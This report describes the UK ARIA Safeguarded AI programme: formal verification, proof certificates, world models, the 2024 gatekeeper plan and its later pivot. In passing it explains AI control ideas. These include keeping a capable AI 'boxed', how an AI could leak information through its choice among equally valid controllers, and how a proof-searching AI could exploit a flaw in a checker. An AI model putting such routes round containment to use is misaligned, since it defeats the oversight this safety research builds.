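# The ARIA Safeguarded AI programme

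## ARIA, formal verification and the programme in outline

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds science in the United Kingdom. The programme pays for mathematics, software and trials that should let AI systems produce code and control software along with mathematical proofs that both behave as intended. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

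ARIA originally planned to show that powerful AI could be deployed behind a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system's output take effect only when it carries a checked safety guarantee. The agency changed the plan in late 2025 and again in early 2026, mainly because AI had advanced faster than it expected. The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) use to write machine-checked proofs, and is testing them first on cybersecurity.

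### ARIA and its Programme Directors

The government set up ARIA in 2022 as a British version of DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, the idea came from Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to Boris Johnson, who wanted an agency free of "red tape". Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told Amin and Wichers that the ARIA Act requires the agency to benefit the UK through economic growth, scientific innovation or a better quality of life. In April 2025 ARIA claimed "unique statutory authorities and significant autonomy" on its *Our team* page. It does not normally take shares or intellectual property rights in the companies it funds. Amin and Wichers question whether the more than £50m that ARIA has given to US technology companies and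 venture capital projects serves the Act's purposes. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams.

ARIA's *A new chapter* (2025) reports that the agency had 16 Programme Directors and had committed over £400m by June 2025. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, resigned on 7 September 2026 after Onwurah raised a conflict of interest over his new post at the AI company Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement.

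ARIA hires a director before the programme exists. The newer version of ARIA's *Our team* describes the steps that follow. The director picks an area of science that looks important and neglected, collects comments on it from other researchers, and defines it as an "opportunity space". Within that space, the director designs a programme with its own budget, and ARIA can also make small speculative grants, which it calls seeds. Teams then apply to funding calls. ARIA calls the successful teams "Creators", but this report calls them "funded teams". A Technical Specialist works with the director to design the programme and to choose and oversee projects, and a Programme Specialist handles project management.

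Directors serve three years, with a possible extension of two. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that the short term forces them to cut projects that are not working and put more into promising ones. ARIA also expects them to redirect teams along the way. The cuts on Safeguarded AI have gone well beyond single projects, as ARIA cancelled one entire strand before its main grant and called off the second phase of another. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, explains that ARIA let the teams already at work on the latter strand finish and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well.

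### What formal verification does

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a written specification, instead of testing samples of its behaviour. For example, a function that computes the absolute value of a whole number x returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. A first attempt at a specification might be that the result is never negative.

A programmer could test the function on 5, −5, 0 and a million random numbers and see no failure. But computers often store whole numbers in 32 bits, which covers the range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Negating the lowest number gives 2,147,483,648, which is too large to fit, and on most processors the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648. So the function returns a negative answer for exactly one input out of about 4.3 billion, and a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of including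 it.

Trying to prove the specification reveals the problem. The proof splits into two cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which meets the specification. If x is negative, the proof must show that −x is positive and fits in the range, but for the lowest number it does not fit. The programmer must then either state an assumption that excludes that input or store the result in a wider format. With either change, the proof succeeds and covers every permitted input.

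The example also shows how a valid proof can mislead. A function that returned 0 for every input would also satisfy "never negative", so the specification must also require the result to be either x or −x. And if the programmer had modelled the numbers as unlimited whole numbers, the faulty version would have passed, because nothing overflows in that model.

Proving that software will balance a power grid safely, unlike proving that an absolute-value function is correct, depends heavily on the outside world. The proof therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann asks for models that can represent both uncertainty where one can put a probability on an outcome and uncertainty where one can only give a range of possibilities, with no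 grounds for weighting them.

A specification states precisely which behaviours are acceptable. In a safety-critical setting, it often sets an upper limit on the probability of harm. One form Ammann gives compares using the system with doing nothing. For example, a specification might require that running a controller adds no more than one in a million (an invented figure) to the yearly chance of a blackout.

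The evidence that a system meets its specification is a proof certificate, a mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Ammann's standard example is the Lyapunov function, which works rather like a measure of the energy left in a system. Suppose a disturbance of size x halves at every step, and take V(x) = x². V is zero when the system is at rest and positive everywhere else, and after one step it falls to x²/4, a quarter of its previous value. This shows that every disturbance dies away, without the need to simulate any of them. For a neural network that controls a grid, finding a suitable V by hand is not realistic. Ammann hopes that a learning system can find one, and that checking it will take far less computation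 than finding it.

### Trusting a proof without trusting its author

A proof checker, or kernel, is a small program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the permitted rules. Its verdict depends only on the proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author was a careful mathematician or an AI system that makes things up. If an AI submits a thousand wrong proofs before a correct one, the checker accepts only the correct one.

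The whole programme depends on this division of labour. AI does the computationally demanding searching, while "the checker stays small and trusted", as Ammann puts it. People can examine a small checker thoroughly once, then use it on more proofs than they could ever read. In the software she wants the programme to build, an agent could add a theorem to the shared store only if it also supplied the proof. Any theorem in the store would then be true, provided the checker is sound and its axioms (the statements it accepts without proof) are right.

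That proviso concerns the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to guarantee its conclusion. It includes the checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, the hardware that runs them, and the stated assumptions. A flaw in the checker would be especially troublesome here, since an AI that searches hard for anything the checker will accept could stumble on the flaw as easily as on a real proof.

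Even with a faultless checker, the specification can leave out something that matters, as "never negative" did. Ammann expects this to become the main worry as proofs get longer. In her account, people come to rely less on the proofs and more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which they have to read carefully, especially if an AI drafted the specification as well as the code. The world model can also be wrong. Her partial remedy is to monitor the system once it is running and raise an alarm when observations no longer fit the model. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system they have, and not an earlier version or a different product.

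Another limit is that the checker can reject bad work but cannot make an AI produce good work. Ammann accepts this, and lists as an open question how much AI can help while its reliability and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what its users intend) remain uncertain. Part of the case for trying comes from DARPA's HACMS programme, which showed that verified components could withstand determined attackers. The human effort of proving scaled poorly with the size of the system, however, and Ammann expects AI to reduce that effort.

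### The people

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", founded the programme. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter, and he joined ARIA in October 2023 with its first group of directors. He wanted AI to have the kind of safety assurance expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. By January 2026 he thought the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage, according to a Guardian interview reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*. He was still Programme Director then, but by the end of April he had handed over the role and become Technical Advisor.

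Nora Ammann, whose background is in complex systems, the philosophy of science and political theory, succeeded him. She had co-founded and led PIBBSS, a research initiative on AI risk and governance. In July 2024 she announced that she was leaving that post to become the programme's Technical Specialist, and ARIA says she in effect ran the programme alongside Dalrymple. She wrote the revised thesis.

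It is unclear who directs the programme now. ARIA's team list still showed Ammann as Programme Director in October 2026. On 23 November, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed four people, none as Programme Director: Maddy McInerney and Izzy Foord, who run operations; Agustín Martínez Suñé, the Science + Technology Lead; and Dalrymple, the Technical Advisor. The list was the same on 2 December, though the page still carried the old announcement that Ammann was taking over. ARIA does not appear to have announced her departure or a replacement.

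It is also unclear whether Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, still advises the programme. ARIA (2024) presented him as its Scientific Director in August 2024. He had written a position paper with Dalrymple and others on "Guaranteed Safe AI", the family of approaches to which the programme belongs. He was to advise mainly on machine learning and industrial applications, the two parts of the plan that ARIA later cancelled or redirected. His name is not on the November or December list either.

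Kathleen Fisher is ARIA's chief executive. The agency chose her from 314 applicants to succeed Ilan Gur, who held the post when the programme began. Fisher worked at DARPA and is the first author of a 2017 account of HACMS, so she knows this field first-hand. In September 2026, under pressure from the House of Lords, she defended ARIA's partnerships with US investors, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

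### Strands, dates and numbers

ARIA divides the programme into numbered Technical Areas, the first of which has four strands. The theory strand develops mathematical languages for models, specifications and certificates. The infrastructure strand turns these languages into software that stores models and checks proofs. The interface strand designs ways for people to write and inspect the models, specifications and certificates. The sociotechnical strand deals with who gets to decide what risk is acceptable, and with what someone such as a regulator would need before acting on a proof.

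The 2024 plan also had a machine-learning strand, which was to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation. ARIA moved that money to the tools. The plan's cyber-physical strand covered systems in which software controls or advises on a physical or operational process, such as a power grid or a supply chain. The cybersecurity strand has since replaced further cyber-physical work.

In the timeline, "by" marks an event for which only the latest possible date is known.

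- Early 2024: ARIA publishes the first programme thesis.
- Mid-2024: the programme gets under way, with £59m to spend over four years, the sum given in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024).
- July 2024: Ammann announces her move to the programme.
- 7 August 2024: ARIA introduces Bengio as Scientific Director; its call for the cyber-physical strand is already out.
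- By 21 November 2024: ARIA names teams in the theory strand.
- 9 April 2025: application date for the infrastructure and interface strands, as listed in ARIA's *Funding opportunities*.
- 28 November 2025: ARIA explains its turn away from the machine-learning strand in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).
- Early 2026: ARIA drops the second phase of the cyber-physical strand and turns to cybersecurity.
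- By 30 April 2026: Dalrymple hands over to Ammann.
- May 2026: ARIA publishes Ammann's revised thesis.
- 4 September 2026: a round of the rolling cybersecurity call opens, with a cut-off of 31 October on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page.
- By 23 November 2026: ARIA lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22m between them.
- End of 2027: the programme is due to finish.

The revised thesis reused the number 2. In documents from before May 2026 "TA2" means machine learning, and in later ones it means applications.

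| Strand | Number in the 2024 plan | Number since May 2026 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1.1 | 1.1 | Some projects active, others closed |
| Infrastructure | 1.2 | 1.2 | Call closed, funding allocated |
| Interface | 1.3 | 1.3 | Call closed, funding allocated |
| Sociotechnical | 1.4 | 1.4 | Call closed, funding allocated |
| Machine-learning | 2 | None | Cancelled |
| Cyber-physical | 3 | None | First phase only; second phase dropped |
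| Cybersecurity | None | 2 | Eight projects, rolling call |

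## The 2024 plan for a verified gatekeeper

Dalrymple set out the original plan in a programme thesis, which ARIA published in February 2024 and revised twice by August without changing the central arrangement. Frontier models, the most capable AI models available, would help people build a gatekeeper for a particular task, such as balancing a power grid. The AI system behind the gatekeeper might be far more capable than any human.

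The revisions concerned how to reach the programme's goal. After commenters said the tools might not suit their eventual users, ARIA moved its call for industrial applications from last to second. In the August revision, version 1.2, ARIA also gave the sociotechnical work its own strand and began to accept a weaker kind of guarantee.

### Why Dalrymple wanted more than testing

In ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple objects to the two usual ways of checking a model before release. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. If they find no problems, they learn little about questions outside the set. Users also build programs that call a model repeatedly, which creates many more untested situations. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, but this takes a lot of their time and they can't try everything.

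*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, points out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. A good test record is a reliable guide only while conditions stay the same. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without help probably fails less than once per million miles, but other drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. Tests may also miss a dangerous combination of events. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* describes a power grid controller that handles equipment failures in all the weather its testers tried, then fails when an unexpected heatwave overheats a transformer just as cloud cuts the supply of renewable energy.

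The guarantee Dalrymple wanted has this form:

for every C in I: the probability that events take an unsafe course ≤ p%

Here C is one set of starting conditions for the system and its surroundings, and I is the family of all such sets that people consider plausible. This limit must hold for every C in I, whereas an evaluation estimates an average over the cases somebody chose. Because I is infinite, only a proof can establish the limit.

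### The workflow on a power grid

ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so a 5% saving (an invented figure) would be worth £350 million a year. The steps below come from ARIA's thesis, but the grid details are made up to illustrate them.

The work starts with the world model. Grid engineers would discuss the grid with an AI system given extra training in writing mathematics, while other AI systems would draw proposals from scientific papers and measurements. Each proposal would be a "patch" to a shared world model, which people would review much as programmers review each other's code. The result would include equations for how the grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and probabilities for the weather and equipment faults. Where nobody can estimate probabilities, as perhaps with the number of unregistered rooftop solar panels, the model would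 contain only a range. Models from different fields should also connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in the grid model. Dalrymple wanted people to audit all of this, since every later proof depends on it. He also limited the AI systems that help write the world model to roughly human level, and allowed strongly superhuman systems only in the later stages.

Stakeholders then agree on a specification. For the grid, the stakeholders might be the operator, the regulator and consumer groups. An AI model turns their discussion into formal statements, which people again review. In a typical statement, if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability of event B by time t₁ must lie within stated limits, whatever the values of the unknowns. For example, if the frequency is normal and reserves are above a set minimum, the chance of a blackout in the next half hour might have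 to stay below one in ten million, however many unregistered solar panels there are.

Next, AI trains a controller in simulation and searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification. The machine-learning strand was to develop the methods for both. The checker, which engineers have also formally verified, then accepts or rejects the certificate. After a rejection, the software should return an error message or a counterexample, such as a cold, still evening when the controller empties the batteries by seven o'clock. The training process can add that evening to its examples before the search resumes.

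Even with a valid certificate, stakeholders would still decide whether to deploy the controller, knowing the proven limits on risk. Once the controller was running, a monitor would compare incoming data with the world model. In AI Frontiers' example, a model that included heat, transformers and cloud would cover their combination even if nobody had thought to test it. If the transformer heated up faster than the model allowed, the proof would no longer apply, and the monitor should raise an alarm.

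Operators can't switch off the control of a national grid when an alarm sounds, so they need a backup controller that aims only at safety and ignores cost. In one design that Dalrymple cites, a verifier checks every action before the main controller takes it. For example, before the main controller sells power from the batteries, the verifier must show that the backup could still very probably return the grid to a safe state after the sale. If it succeeds in time, the sale goes ahead. If it fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the check on the previous action has already shown that it can recover. Engineers can therefore prove by induction that if recovery is possible at the start, it remains possible at each later step.

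A backup doesn't remove the risk that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a decision every ten seconds and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 99.1% for a day but only about 4% for a year. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. This helps only if engineers use the new data to correct the model, because the probabilities for 365 daily guarantees from an unchanged model multiply to the same 4%.

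### Capping harm relative to doing nothing

The comparison with doing nothing, which Ammann kept in 2026, comes from the 2024 thesis. In slightly simplified notation, ARIA writes the limit as:

P( there is a person v such that Harmed(v) with AIController, and not Harmed(v) with DoNothing ) < 10⁻⁴

The probability covers everything uncertain in the world model, including weather and equipment faults. Each way these uncertainties could turn out is considered twice, once with the controller and once without. A case counts against the controller if at least one person is harmed who would have been safe without it.

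This is stricter than a limit on the overall increase in risk. For example, out of a million possible days, people might come to harm on 300 without the controller and on 170 with it. But on 150 of those 170 days, the controller harms somebody who would have been safe without it. The controller would fail even though it cuts harmful days by more than 40%, because 150 in a million exceeds the limit of 100 in a million, and the harm it prevents doesn't offset the harm it causes.

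Whether a controller passes depends largely on what "doing nothing" means. If it means that nobody balances the grid, the grid would soon collapse and harm most of the people a bad controller would harm, so almost any controller would pass. For a grid, a sensible baseline is the present operators carrying on as usual.

Dalrymple and colleagues define harm in a way that makes this choice explicit. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a stated default, and if a different event would have led to a better outcome. The default stands for what is normal in the circumstances, so somebody has to choose it. They call the definition a starting point and expect it to be hard to apply in a complex world model.

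### The formal frame and its levels

Dalrymple, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark found out how similar their research plans were at the AI summit at Bletchley. With 13 co-authors, they then wrote the paper on guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such a system with four objects:

- The policy π is the AI system's rule for acting. It takes past observations and actions and gives probabilities for the next action.
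- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set has one member if the odds are known and more if they are not, for instance if the chance of cloud lies somewhere between 10% and 30%.
- The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of harm.
- The verifier V computes that number or a range that contains it.

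The system qualifies if V's answer falls in a permitted set. For the harm limit above, an answer of "between 0 and 0.00008" would pass, but "between 0 and 0.0002" would fail even if the true value were below the limit, because the range includes values above it. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution if feasible.

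Each component can be more or less rigorous. The paper ranks approaches by how much safety they would give if they worked, not by how likely they are to work.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator trained on data | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
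| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
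| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states too |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Level 6, with likely failures searched first |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
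| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

One system can mix levels. Engineers might describe a grid's sensors very rigorously but allow households to use any amount of power within a range, since nobody can predict each household's use exactly. Level 10 is unnecessary for a formal proof, because people only need to understand the checker, which may be a few hundred lines long.

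For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. In its earlier thesis, ARIA asked for certificates that set an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is level 9. Three months after the paper, ARIA accepted levels 7 to 9 in version 1.2 of the thesis. At level 7, the estimate would become correct if the computation ran forever, but nobody knows how far off it is when the computation stops. The change made more methods eligible for funding, including some whose guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues do not count as strong.

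The paper also discusses eight possible uses, from household robots to stabilising the climate. One is to have AI rewrite faulty old software as verified code so that attackers have fewer ways in. ARIA turned to similar cybersecurity work in 2026. Dalrymple and colleagues expected such partial successes to be useful even if the larger aims proved out of reach.

### From a demonstration to an agreement

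Dalrymple wanted the first demonstration to change how people developed AI everywhere. Researchers would conclude that guarantees were feasible, and the leading players would then agree to use frontier AI only in systems that provided such guarantees. In time, these systems would help defend humanity against "rogue" AIs, and it would become safe to lift the restriction. ARIA's thesis sets two conditions: the whole process should take less than 15 years, and meanwhile the restricted systems should provide more than 5% of the value that unrestricted AI would.

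A two-player game in the appendix illustrates why these numbers matter. Each player, perhaps a company or a state, chooses either safe design or mainstream AI. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and safe design has a 0.6% chance. If there is an accident, everyone gets 0. Otherwise, a player who wins the race using mainstream AI gets 1, and a player who loses to mainstream AI gets 0.1. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival has a 5% chance of winning the race.

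Safe design earns only a fraction α₀ of mainstream returns for T years, and full returns after that. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, the fraction of total value that it keeps is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533.

In the case Dalrymple labels "reality after a successful programme", T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%. Safe design then keeps about 66% of the value, and a player's expected payoffs are as follows.

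| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose safe design, neither gains by switching alone, so the agreement is a Nash equilibrium. Both choosing mainstream AI is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other side cooperates too. On these payoffs, a player should choose safe design only if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. So even if the technical work succeeded completely, each side would still need a reason to trust the other.

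The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the "minimally confident" value rather than estimating it from evidence. If that chance is below about 34% and the other figures stay the same, a player does better by choosing mainstream AI even when its rival has chosen safe design. For someone who puts the chance at 10%, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would gain from an agreement but each has a reason to break it.

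Players act on what they believe, so Dalrymple also had to guess how much the programme would change their beliefs. ARIA places opinion in 2024 at 30 years of research and 3% of the value, where neither side would want an agreement. A successful programme would move opinion to 13 years and 6%. With these figures, the formula gives 0.53 for keeping to the agreement and 0.50 for breaking it.

Certificates might provide some of the missing trust. Dalrymple and colleagues compare them with nuclear inspections, which helped make treaties possible by letting governments check on each other. ARIA wanted the modelling and checking tools to be open source so that rivals could verify certificates from each other's systems without intellectual property complications. In version 1.2, ARIA proposed joint workshops, working groups and exchanges with other countries, but it had no treaty or negotiating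 process in mind.

### Success criteria and milestones

ARIA wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field by the end of the programme. In it, an AI system that advised operators or ran a process itself had to improve on existing operations in performance and robustness. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds at present value.

Each part of the programme was also meant to refute a sceptical claim. Some people held that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, and the theory, infrastructure and interface strands were to answer them with a tool that experts without mathematical training could use. Others thought a certified system could not compete economically, so the machine-learning strand was to show, in simulation, a controller with proven limits on risk that outperformed uncertified ones. A third objection was that no one would use such systems,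 so the cyber-physical strand was to get an organisation to keep one in production. ARIA would have considered any one of these results valuable, and all three together a "viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI".

ARIA looked for fields whose underlying science was already well understood and whose difficulty came from having many interacting parts. A suitable problem would come in several sizes, from almost trivial to so large that solving it would be a major advance, and would have an existing method to beat. Grid balancing fits this description well.

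The thesis gives an order for funding calls but no dated technical milestones. Theory came first, then a small first phase of industrial applications, the machine-learning strand, and the remaining tools. ARIA planned to fund many part-time application teams at first, then two to four full teams. It would judge the theory teams largely by how much they built on each other's work, the infrastructure team by whether its software met the agreed requirements, and the interface team by users' reviews.

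| Link in the plan | Kind | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and AI can write a sound world model and formal specification | Technical | A tool that non-mathematicians can use |
| Stakeholders agree how much risk is acceptable | Political | A workable process for deciding |
| AI can produce a controller that is both certified and competitive | Technical | Better results in simulation than uncertified controllers |
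| An organisation adopts the controller | Commercial | A system maintained in production |
| Researchers come to believe that guarantees are feasible | Scientific opinion | Consensus on under 15 years and over 5% of the value |
| Leading players agree to deploy powerful AI only with guarantees | Political | An agreement that each side expects the other to keep |
| Guaranteed systems protect people from rogue AIs | Technical, after the programme | Risk reduced to an acceptable level |

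ARIA had practical tests for the technical and commercial parts of the programme, but no test of whether the leading players were moving towards an agreement. In May 2026, ARIA concluded that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

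## The machine-learning plan and why it was cancelled

The machine-learning strand was meant to provide the AI for the gatekeeper plan, both the assistants to help experts write world models and the systems to search for controllers and certificates. ARIA reserved £18m for it, about 30% of the programme's budget, and planned to give all of it to a single non-profit organisation chosen by competition. ARIA stopped the competition in autumn 2025, after paying several teams to write proposals. By then Dalrymple expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the abilities the organisation was supposed to develop.

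### The four objectives

In its April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA suggested that the organisation copy an existing frontier model and train each copy further for a different job, rather than train a large model from scratch. ARIA set four objectives and told applicants not to tackle them in isolation or in sequence, because they depended closely on each other.

World modelling means turning what people know about a system into mathematics that a computer can reason with. The model had to agree with current science and predict what any relevant intervention would do. For a power grid, it might predict how the frequency changes when an operator disconnects a wind farm. The world-modelling objective also covered the specifications for safety and for success at the task.

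Coherent reasoning means drawing correct conclusions from that model. A language model that answers two questions separately might give a 10% chance that a power line fails tonight and an 85% chance that it survives. Exact calculation from one world model rules out such contradictions, but it quickly becomes too slow. A grid with 50 lines that can each work or fail has more than a million billion possible combinations. ARIA suggested two ways round this. One is amortised inference, in which engineers train a neural network in advance on many sample questions so that it can give quick approximate answers. The other is to use a neural network to guide an exact search by selecting where to look first, so that a bad selection wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong answer.

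Safety verification checks whether the risk of a proposed action or plan is within the specification. An AI model could search for a proof certificate, or amortised inference could estimate the probability of harm. The second method would give only the weaker kind of guarantee that ARIA had begun to accept in 2024. Either way, the system should reject any plan whose estimated limit on risk is above the threshold.

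Policy training produces the controller and the backup that takes over when verification fails. The guarantee covers a stated period, and ARIA was mainly interested in harm that the AI system itself would cause. If a storm brought down a power line, the damage would presumably not count against the controller unless the controller's actions made it worse.

| Objective | Input | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
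| World modelling | Expert and scientific knowledge | World model and specifications | People can audit it; it fits current science and predicts the effects of interventions |
| Coherent reasoning | World model and a question about it | A conclusion or probability | Answers are consistent with the model and quick enough to use |
| Safety verification | World model, specification and proposed plan | Certificate or estimated limit on risk | Plans above the risk threshold are rejected |
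| Policy training | The results of the other three | Controller and backup | Better performance and robustness than uncertified AI agents |

ARIA was willing to use a highly advanced AI that would be unsafe to deploy directly to find controllers and certificates, as long as engineers kept it securely "boxed". The certificate had to show that the AI's solution was correct and unique. ARIA's call doesn't explain why the solution had to be unique, but the requirement was probably meant to prevent hidden messages. An AI that can choose among 1,024 equally good controllers can send ten bits of information out of the box through its choice.

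ARIA set no target figures for the objectives. It asked applicants to propose a measure for each one and to find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. Applicants also had to forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI and "assuming no slowdown".

That last question bears directly on whether the grant was worth making. Suppose existing models could certify 10% of a set of test plans in 2025, and a team expected to reach 70% by the end of 2027. If general progress alone would bring the figure to 30%, the team adds 40 percentage points. If it would bring the figure to 65%, the team adds five. (These figures are invented.)

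The timetable was another difficulty. ARIA planned for the grant to run from the start of 2026 until the programme ended in December 2027. The full specification for the modelling and proof language was due from the theory strand in September 2026, and the finished software was due from the infrastructure and interface teams in August or September 2027. So the machine-learning team would have had the finished tools for only about four months of its two years. The team was also supposed to approve the requirements for those tools in May 2026 and maintain the code once they were finished, so by cancelling the strand ARIA lost the organisation it had chosen for both jobs.

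### A competition to found an organisation

ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) invited individuals who might join a founding team and existing organisations, such as AI companies, that might help set one up. ARIA hoped to open the first phase by the end of that year but did not publish the call until 2 April 2025.

In the first phase, ARIA offered a total of £1m to up to five teams. Each team, the equivalent of one or two full-time people, would spend three and a half months on a full proposal and could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. Teams that missed the 30 April deadline could send in a shorter application until 17 August, for a chance of a meeting but no funding.

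The competition for the £18m opened on 25 June, and teams without a first-phase grant could also apply. ARIA allowed up to 10 pages for the five technical questions and up to 40 for the nine organisational ones. Proposals were due on 1 October, with interviews in November and a final choice by December.

ARIA considered the organisation so important because it expected the technology to be dangerous if it worked. An AI that can plan how to keep a grid running can perhaps also plan how to shut it down. ARIA warned of "substantial misuse risks" and wanted security good enough to stop the capabilities from spreading, since nobody could reverse the spread.

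The organisation had to be in the UK and have a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about its AI served humanity. These included decisions to publish research, sell licences, give outsiders access or release model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). For-profit companies and universities could not receive the grant, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. But they could set up an affiliated non-profit, which could share their brand, staff and money as long as it had its own board and legal structure.

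Several of the questions were about how the founders would make non-profit status as hard as possible to undo, prevent the technology from leaving the organisation through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence, and obtain enough money and computing power without giving the suppliers influence over the board. ARIA admitted that it did not know the best structure and reserved the right to pass on general governance ideas from one applicant to another.

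Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders, conditional on winning ARIA's grant. This money would pay for non-research running costs and add to the research budget. ARIA also asked for a long-term plan to raise funds elsewhere, because it wanted the organisation to eventually become independent of ARIA.

The security conditions would have made this strand much more secretive than the others. In 2024 ARIA wanted to avoid leaks of model weights and even of "most concrete algorithmic ideas", and it expected trade secrets to suit most inventions better than patents. A year later it kept the secure setting but let applicants propose their own policy on intellectual property. The checking tools were to be open source. This is compatible with secrecy because someone can check a certificate without knowing how an AI found it. But no checker can certify that a world model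 is true, and secrecy would have made it harder for other researchers to judge or reproduce the work on these models.

ARIA still wanted the organisation to cooperate with foreign partners, particularly by sharing information that would help their systems work together safely. It hoped this would reduce the pressure to get ahead by compromising on safety.

ARIA's public lists don't make clear who the first-phase teams were. In June 2025 ARIA reported that it had funded "a handful of teams". Its list of funded projects gives names and titles for the theory strand, but for the machine-learning strand it gives only the limit of five teams and a note that the strand "has been cancelled as part of a strategic pivot". The list includes none of the machine-learning teams' proposals, so outsiders can't compare them with what commercial models have since achieved. The teams' governance plans might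 still be useful to anyone who wants to found a similar organisation, and ARIA had allowed applicants to publish them.

### How ARIA stopped the competition

Dalrymple described the decision in an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025. Close to the application deadline, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably not select any team. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, as did Gur, then the chief executive.

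ARIA had always kept the option of making no award, and in its April call it explained that it might not have enough confidence in any of the applicants. Dalrymple gave a different reason, which would have applied even to a strong team. He thought a dedicated team was worth much less than when the programme began, because many of the capabilities it was to develop would probably "come online soon by default". ARIA decided instead to broaden the programme's own tools, which future frontier models could then use.

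His evidence was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He had seen the same pattern in results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, and said he was responding to a trend across the last four or five models. ARIA illustrated the interview with data from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. Its researchers give an AI model tasks, mostly in software, and measure how long each one takes skilled people. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for an hour, or that it can do everything a person can do in an hour.

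Dalrymple's surprise is understandable. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a later version of these measurements, METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. At that rate, it would have been a little under two hours when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, just over three and a half hours.

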